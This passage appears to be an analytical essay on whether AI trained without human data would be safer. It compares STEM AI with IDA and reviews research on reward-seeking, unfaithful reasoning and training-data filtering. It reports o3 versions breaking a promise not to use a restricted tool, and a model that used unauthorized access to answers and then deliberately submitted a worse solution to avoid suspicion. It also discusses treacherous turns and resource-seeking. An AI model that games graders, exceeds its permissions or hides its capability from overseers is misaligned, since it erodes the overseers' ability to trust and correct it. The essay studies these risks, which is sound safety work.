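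The first term is how often the model does $f$ when it believes that the grader, $G$, rewards $f$ and the developer, $D$, wants the opposite. The second term is how often it does $f$ when it believes that $D$ wants $f$ and $G$ rewards the opposite. A model that ignored both would have a gap of zero, and one that did what $D$ wanted would have a negative gap.

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports results for versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during one long run of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but can't finish a coding task without it. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

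| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In tests on coding style, the models also increasingly followed the grader's preferences, while their responses to other authorities changed comparatively little. In one transcript, a user asked for a random odd number, but the model answered 4 after seeing a stray block of data about a grader that rewarded even numbers.

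This also happens outside experiments. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current AIs as routinely taking unintended actions to score well, such as training on the test set or playing down problems. However, vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, did not find the effect when repeating the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. This was one person's course project on a different model, so it mainly shows that reinforcement learning doesn't always have this result.

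Researchers are also studying when a trait like this will spread. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. An earlier blog post, *Physics of RL*, uses a toy model to suggest that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. This may apply to an AI that can reason across physics, since it would need very varied training.

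Suppose a system trains on 1,000 kinds of problem for equal lengths of time. A trick that works on only one kind gets a thousandth of the practice, while the habit of working out what the grader rewards gets practice on all of them. In the model, this habit becomes more common as variety increases, provided that it helps on average and carries over to new problems at least as well as the specialized tricks do. With enough variety, it becomes dominant even if it is very rare at first. But a commenter on the post pointed out that arithmetic also carries over well and isn't reward-seeking. Good general reasoning might therefore become dominant instead, especially if the grader is accurate and studying the grader brings no advantage.

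It is unclear how much of this applies to a system trained from scratch, because o3 and the other models had learned from human text before reinforcement learning began. That text could have included descriptions of graders and how developers train AI. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which traits present at the start have an advantage. A system with random weights would have no concept of a grader, so reward-seeking would start from almost nothing.

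Training without human signals might only delay reward-seeking. Suppose reward-seeking helps enough for its odds to double every 100 training steps. Starting at a probability of 1%, it would reach 50% after about 660 steps. Starting at one in a million, it would take about 2,000. It would stay rare only if the system learned an equally effective method before then, since reward-seeking would then have no advantage.

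Researchers would also have more trouble measuring reward-seeking in such a system. Højmark and colleagues changed their models' beliefs by training them on documents, which wouldn't work on a system that can't read. Researchers could instead change the checker and see whether the system's behavior follows, but the system would have to learn about the change from its rewards. It would then be hard to tell whether the system had been reward-seeking all along or had learned a new task.

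### Can people read the reasoning?

Most leading language models write out their reasoning before they act. People can usually follow this reasoning because the models learned to write from people. Even R1-Zero's mixture of English and Chinese was readable to someone who knew both. Overseers wouldn't have this source of information with a system like AlphaZero, whose reasoning consists of move probabilities and values.

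Reading models' reasoning has already revealed behavior that nobody was looking for. While reviewing routine tests of the language model GLM-5.3, Højmark and Newman noticed it reasoning about how its actions might affect later training (*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, 2026). A model with bad goals would need to reason like this to fake good behavior until training was over. In their examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers shared. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* describes a more troubling case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos. The model had gained unauthorized access to the correct answers and deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

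A model's written reasoning can omit what influenced its answer. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints to questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Højmark and colleagues found a smaller discrepancy. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of o3 wrote about their grader in 30–32% of transcripts but acted to satisfy it in 39–42%. In at least 7% of transcripts, then, the model did so without writing about the grader.

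In *Foundation Models for Oversight*, Steinhardt (2026) writes that overseers would also like to know whether a model's written reasoning leads to its answer or only justifies one it had already settled on. Yudkowsky (2026), in *The Talker Does Not Control The Doer (in Current AIs)*, goes further, arguing that the part of a model that talks to people and seems eager to obey doesn't control the part that writes the code. Yudkowsky compares the talking part to a sincere ambassador whose government is preparing for war without telling him. If Yudkowsky is right, friendly, readable text could make people trust a system too much. An AI without language would at least not give them this false reassurance.

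On balance, the evidence still favors readable reasoning, because overseers who know it is incomplete can still learn a great deal from it. Developers could try to get the same benefit by teaching a finished physics system to explain itself in English, but they would have to train it on human text and reward it for explanations that people find convincing, which is what Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to avoid.

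### Can a system be kept from learning about people?

Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that it would be difficult to train a useful AI without any information about humans. An AI can hardly design a good transit system without knowing something about its passengers. Even abstract puzzles contain a little information about whoever chose them. They also cite work by Shah and colleagues on inferring what people want from how they have left the world. For example, an unbroken vase in the middle of a busy room suggests that the people there have taken care not to knock it over.

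Software and hardware contain clues too. A simulator might advance in steps of exactly 0.01 seconds and use masses that are unusually often multiples of ten, so a system could infer that whoever built its world counts in tens. If its problems get harder whenever it improves, it could infer that someone or something is monitoring its progress. Hobson warned about such "side channels" even when people do nothing but solve equations. Garrabrant agreed that they exist and would be a worry in the limit, but thought a system might be able to monitor itself for them and achieve something great before they caused trouble.

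Human information could also leak in through other AI systems. For example, developers might use a language model to write practice problems and filter out any that mention people. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, found that such filters work surprisingly badly when one language model learns from another's answers. They studied traits such as confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail in a contrived test. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the answers removed a trait, but deleting those prompts from the training data did not. Other examples must therefore have carried the trait too, and Engels and Nanda don't know which ones. Some transfer of this kind happens only when both models started from the same weights. A physics system that started from its own random weights would avoid that kind of transfer,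 but perhaps not other kinds.

The kind of information that leaks matters more than the amount. A system could learn that an overseer exists from very little information, but persuading an engineer to switch off a safeguard takes detailed knowledge of people, which the system is unlikely to get from clues such as round numbers in a simulator. These leaks would therefore weaken the case for such a system but not defeat it.

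General reasoning about agents might be a bigger problem. An audience member, Gurkenglas, pointed out that an AI that understands agency might attack whoever is running its simulation without knowing that they are human. AI can also learn some forms of deception without human examples. The poker program Pluribus, which beat leading professionals in 2019, learned to bluff by playing against copies of itself. Bluffing in poker is still far from manipulating people in the real world, because poker has fixed rules and few possible bluffs. But a physics system that learned by competing against copies of itself could learn the general idea of hiding its intentions.

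Designers could avoid competitive training, but Garrabrant feared that this might not be enough. A system may have to decide how to divide its own time and effort among problems, which is a little like being an agent. If every very capable reasoner has to think about agents, nobody could build one that is good at physics but has no concept of an overseer. Garrabrant was unsure which parts of agency are unavoidable, and said this question was a big part of a gap in his understanding. He said that if certain parts are unavoidable, many plans would seem to be doomed.

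### Somewhat superhuman and arbitrarily capable systems

Shah's view of the risk depended on how capable the system was. If it was somewhat smarter than people, he thought that training it only on science and engineering problems (which Evan Hubinger calls STEM AI) was the less risky option. The main danger is a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to stop obeying. To succeed, the AI has to predict how people will react, and a system that knows almost nothing about people probably can't.

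For an arbitrarily capable system, Shah was "way more scared" of the STEM approach. If such a system has goals, it will probably want more resources. To get them, it has to study the outside world, including people, and it could learn about them so quickly that its early ignorance would no longer protect anyone. With IDA, Shah said, one can at least hope that training has made the system really try to help. Garrabrant accepted much of this. He didn't want people to rely on systems without human models forever, and he agreed that using them would postpone the problem of giving AI good values.

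Neither of them knew how capable a system would have to be for this to happen. It probably also depends on what the system can observe. A program that sees only equations has little opportunity to study people, however clever it is, while one that runs a laboratory can learn from cameras, deliveries and technicians. Silver and Sutton want agents to learn from years of experience in the real world, and such an agent would learn about people much sooner than a theorem prover would.

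Garrabrant said that the two approaches carry different kinds of risk, but he didn't claim that the one without human models was safer overall. An AI that learns to reason without people may do so in a way that nobody understands. If it learns from people, it is hard to tell its honest thoughts about them from manipulative ones. He thought at one point that IDA might be riskier, but then said he wasn't confident. Because he was pessimistic about every approach he knew, he wanted researchers to study both, in case one of the risks turned out to be smaller than it looked. Shah expected oversight to be good enough to prevent manipulation, so he saw less need for an alternative.

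Today's leading models have some of both risks. They learned about people from an enormous amount of text, and much of their later training rewards results regardless of how the model reached them.

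## What should safety planners do with either answer?

The best-known plan for avoiding the risks of human models is STEM AI. Evan Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described it in 2020 in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would also use transparency tools, which reveal what a model is computing, to make sure that its computations concern only those subjects.

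### Four tests for STEM AI

Hubinger judged every proposal by the same four tests:

| Test | Question | Hubinger's view of STEM AI |
|---|---|---|
| Outer alignment | If the model really pursued the goal its developers trained it on, would people like the result? | Probably not, for the most capable systems |
| Inner alignment | Does training produce a model that actually pursues that goal? | Unclear |
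| Training competitiveness | Could a developer with a reasonable lead use this method without losing the lead? | Depends on how hard science is for machine learning, compared with language or robotics |
| Performance competitiveness | Would the finished system do what people want advanced AI for? | Partly |

STEM AI probably fails the first test because, as Shah worried, a very capable system might seek more resources, which could bring it into conflict with people. Developers would have to prevent such motives from forming. Limiting the model's reasoning to science isn't quite enough, because it could design a second model that reasons about the outside world.

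Hubinger saw two ways to deal with this. Developers could try to prevent the model from doing any goal-directed search of its own, or make sure that any such search is "myopic", meaning it judges each answer by a fixed standard and ignores the answer's consequences. A myopic system that calculates a satellite's orbit would never consider whether a different answer might get it more computing time. Hubinger hoped that either condition would be easier to enforce in a model that doesn't model people, since modeling agents may make a system more like an agent itself.

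Hubinger left the third test open in 2020. The evidence since then mostly counts against a version trained from scratch, since programs that started from axioms are still proving textbook exercises while models pretrained on human text solve famous open problems. If training from scratch needed ten times as much computation, a developer whose computing budget triples every year would take about two years to make up the difference, and few developers are likely to have a lead that long.

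On the fourth test, Hubinger thought that purely scientific work, such as curing major diseases or developing nanotechnology, might be worth more than anything else AI could do. But STEM AI is the only one of the 11 proposals that can't help with alignment, the problem of making AI do what people want. Alignment requires thinking about people, which STEM AI has to avoid to stay safe. It might therefore create what Hubinger, following Nick Bostrom, calls a vulnerable world. If it designed much better computer chips, for example, many more developers could build powerful AI without knowing any better how to make it safe.

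### Garrabrant's three-part claim

Garrabrant's case for this kind of system combines three claims. Someone can build an AI that does superhuman physics without modeling people, it would be safer than the alternatives, and it would be enough to "save the world", meaning to get humanity safely past the dangers of advanced AI. The chance that all three are true is

$$P = P(\text{built}) \times P(\text{safer}\mid\text{built}) \times P(\text{enough}\mid\text{built and safer})$$

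where the vertical bar means "given". Garrabrant gave no numbers, but he called the probability of the second claim moderate and that of the third "small but non-negligible". With 30%, 50% and 10% as illustrations, the product is 1.5%.

He thought such a chance still deserved a lot of attention, partly because he didn't expect any other plan to work. If the other plans together have a 10% chance of success, adding an independent plan with a 1.5% chance raises the total to 11.35%. If the others have an 80% chance, adding it raises the total only to 80.3%.

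According to Shah, Garrabrant also thought this approach was much more neglected than improving human oversight. Suppose 100 researchers work on overseeing systems that model people, one works on systems that don't, and each doubling of effort raises a plan's chance of success by a tenth of its current value. A new researcher who joins the neglected plan doubles the effort, which adds 0.15 percentage points to its 1.5% chance of success. If the oversight plan has a 50% chance, the same person would add only about 0.07 points there, even though that plan is 33 times as likely to succeed.

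Small disagreements about the three claims can reverse this conclusion. Shah said he was more pessimistic than Garrabrant about each of them, "but not by much". If each probability is a third lower, the product falls from 1.5% to 0.44%. The new researcher would then add only 0.04 points to the neglected plan and should join the main one.

Shah thought that IDA was "many orders of magnitude more likely to work" as a complete plan, by which he meant over 100 times more likely. He preferred a plan that was likely to work and might halve the risk to one that probably wouldn't work. But he favored steering AI toward physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing, because he thought the task usually affects how much a system learns about people more than the source of feedback does. Planners can follow this advice with today's models, whichever of the two is right about research.

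### What a science-only system could do

The third claim seems the weakest. Steve Byrnes, an audience member, objected that an AI that can't interact with people would be uncompetitive and couldn't do much about the larger problem. Garrabrant's main example of a use for such an AI was inventing a reliable way to scan brains. People could then run detailed copies of human minds on computers and have them work on AI safety.

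Hobson suggested stating the first step without mentioning people, by requiring the AI to extract all the useful information it could from any sample of biological material, ignoring random heat noise. Garrabrant would have organized the copied minds as an enormous tree, in which each mind answers a question by passing parts of it to others. IDA is meant to approximate such a tree with trained models, but Garrabrant thought a tree of actual copied minds would be much safer. Hobson asked why the tree was needed, when copies of safety researchers could live in a virtual village and do a hundred years of research in five real minutes. They would have to run about ten million times as fast as a human brain.

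Garrabrant's own version involved turning Jupiter into a supercomputer. He called it a "silly plan" and meant it only as a proof of concept, but it shows where a science-only system would have to stop. A brain scan contains a huge amount of information about a person, so the system that designed the scanner couldn't help interpret the scans or fix a faulty copy without learning about people. Researchers would have to do that themselves or use a different AI. The copies might also go wrong for reasons unrelated to the scanner. Hobson expected a small tree of copied people to keep human values roughly intact, but feared that a large one would be taken over by ideas that are very good at spreading.

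Garrabrant admitted that he couldn't give a good story based on real physics. He instead described an imaginary world in which reversing one particular cryptographic hash unlocks unlimited computing power. In that world, a system that could only reverse the hash would be enough, since people could then run the tree of copied minds. He concluded that whether narrow scientific skill is enough depends on the physical world rather than on how intelligence works. His example is a good reason not to rule the idea out, but it doesn't make the idea more likely to work in our world.

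Others considered whether new technology could give its owners enough power to manage the problem. Ben Pace, who ran the question session, imagined someone inventing nuclear weapons in 1800 and thought such a lead would bring a lot of influence. Shah doubted that it would help anyone who wasn't already a major power, and Hobson couldn't see how to use such a weapon to take control without terrible destruction. Joe Collman then asked what would make the world safe afterward, since whoever was in charge would still face the danger of someone building an unsafe AI.

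Collman's question is hard to answer with science alone. Money from new medicines could pay for alignment research, as Hubinger suggested, and a government with a large technological lead might persuade others to slow down. In both cases, the science-only system supplies resources that its owners must choose to use for safety. Mathematics might contribute more directly. Gurkenglas suggested that decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, might be nearly all that AI safety requires. But Garrabrant called a system that thinks about agents in general "already scary", though less so than one that thinks about people, and Shah would have excluded the subject. It would be safer to have a theorem prover check that the software confining another AI meets its specification, but people would have to write the specification.

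### If the answer is yes

If AI can become superhuman at science without learning from people, planners could use such systems for problems whose answers a program or a measurement can check, while keeping them away from the internet and from anything that describes their operators. Models that know about people would still do the work that requires that knowledge. This division is most useful if the science-only systems arrive early or are cheap to train. Text-trained models are already excellent at research calculations, so safety would be the only reason to choose a late and expensive alternative.

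The same discovery would be available to everyone, including companies such as Ineffable Intelligence that want to do without human data for other reasons. A developer would no longer need an enormous collection of text or millions of users' conversations to compete. But it would need a lot of computing power, so rules based on computing power could still cover it.

Rules about training data would become much less useful. Removing every document about dangerous viruses would achieve very little if the developer's agent practices on a good simulator of viruses. Planners would have to ask what a system can experiment on as well as what it has read. They would also need different tests, because a system that can't read can't answer written questions about weapons. Evaluators would have to give it tasks in a form it can process and watch what it does.

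### If the answer is no, or yes at great cost

If the answer is no, every competitive system will contain a lot of information about people. Overseers couldn't do what Garrabrant wanted and stop a model whenever it reasons about people, so they would have to learn to tell honest help from manipulation. Most of the effort should go into the kind of oversight Shah favored, even if Garrabrant was right about how hard such oversight is.

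Perhaps the most likely case is that AI can be trained without learning from humans, but that doing so is far more expensive. Developers would then have little reason to do it voluntarily. Garrabrant suggested that AI might have developed with fewer models of humans if nobody had worried about safety. Shah replied that developers would have turned to human feedback anyway, because it is much easier than writing down a reward, and Garrabrant conceded that this was probably right. A government could still pay the extra cost for a few especially dangerous uses, or an agreement could require every developer to pay it. For other uses, planners would need a cheaper way to limit what models know about people.

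### Removing knowledge by filtering the training data

Developers can already remove some subjects from a model's training text. In the largest open test, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) tried to keep language models from learning about biological weapons. They removed any document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious ones, which came to 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. They then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch.

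The filtered models did no better than chance at questions on the removed subject when they evaluated each answer separately. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities, although they warn that removing so much text could have effects that standard tests miss. The models also learned little of the subject from 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the missing material. But they could use a passage containing the answer when given one.

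Other experiments had similar results. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes removing text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data. Accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing would get 25%, filtering removed a third of the model's accuracy above chance, with no significant loss on other tests.

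Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge from models by filtering individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Token filtering slightly reduced the model's knowledge of biology and had no visible effect on its knowledge of other sciences. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size.

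Missing knowledge can be easy to recover even when the gap is large. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained chess models only on games in which no king was ever in check. When tested on positions with a check, these models ranked the human player's move top among the legal replies in 65–68% of games, compared with 68–71% for models with normal training. They had learned from other positions most of what makes a good reply. In a related experiment, the models had seen checks but had never trained on the replies. They often chose illegal moves, but the best-trained ones reached a set level of skill with less than 1% of the data that a new model needed, or up to 7.5% counting a short warm-up.

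Marosi and Antal found the same pattern in a model with 7 billion weights after removing 97% of the text about the programming language Rust. It predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, compared with 76% for an unfiltered model. It made up half of this difference with 2.1% of the data that the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy. They conclude that filtering only delays an ability, and that better models need less data to regain it. This supports Shah's worry that a very capable science system could learn about people quickly once it had a reason to.

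However, the chess models had a lot of related material to build on. When the researchers also removed positions where a careless move would expose the king from the training data, the estimated help from the rest of the data fell by 63%, compared with 19–33% when they removed other positions at random. A system that had never learned about language or agents would have much less to build on than a language model with a few subjects missing.

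### Could a filter remove people?

Weapons biology is a good subject for a filter because it appears in a small share of documents and has its own vocabulary. Knowledge of people is harder to filter because it is in almost everything people write. Even a physics paper shows what its author expected readers to find convincing or hard to follow. A filter strict enough to remove that knowledge would remove most of the text, including the examples of reasoning that make pretraining so useful.

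When Rathi and Radford removed between 3% and 50% of training tokens, stricter filters made models worse at everything. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) examines filters that discard low-quality text and finds that "no filter can be the best filter" for language models. If even poor text is worth keeping, a developer who removes most good text will probably fall far behind.

A model can also infer missing knowledge from the training data that remains. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points to evidence that language models can infer general knowledge from information scattered through their training data. The missing knowledge would also be easy to restore. O'Brien and colleagues argue that collecting good text about biological weapons could be a real obstacle for an attacker, since a comparable set of documents and test questions cost over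 $200,000 to make. But text about people is free and easy to find, and a model that can search the internet can read it there.

Developers could instead let a model learn about people but keep that knowledge in a part they can remove. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes training a model on Wikipedia so that its knowledge of biology collected in certain weights, which the researchers then erased. This removed biology with less loss of other knowledge than filtering caused. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) reports that models with removable modules closely match filtered ones after a single training run, whereas filtering needs a new run for every combination of subjects. A developer could then use the full model to talk to customers and a version without the human psychology module to design detectors.

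This might work for facts about psychology, but probably not for everything a model knows about how people think. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) found that removing knowledge after training went badly whenever the unwanted knowledge and useful skills shared weights. A language model learns to reason about physics by predicting what physicists would write, so its skill at physics may be hard to separate from its model of physicists.

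A more realistic target for removal is text that would help a model deceive its overseers. Chen and colleagues suggest removing research papers that describe effective ways for an AI to scheme or sabotage, and Rathi and Radford suggest removing information about how developers test and monitor models. Such text is a small part of the training data, so removing it should have little effect on a model's scientific ability.

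It is less clear that filtering would make a model behave better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrower behaviors. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise facts, which come from few documents, but not for general tendencies such as complying with harmful requests. Filtering might therefore keep a model from knowing how a particular monitor works without making it less inclined to deceive. The filtered model would also be worse at helping researchers design monitors, which is a smaller version of Hubinger's objection to STEM AI.
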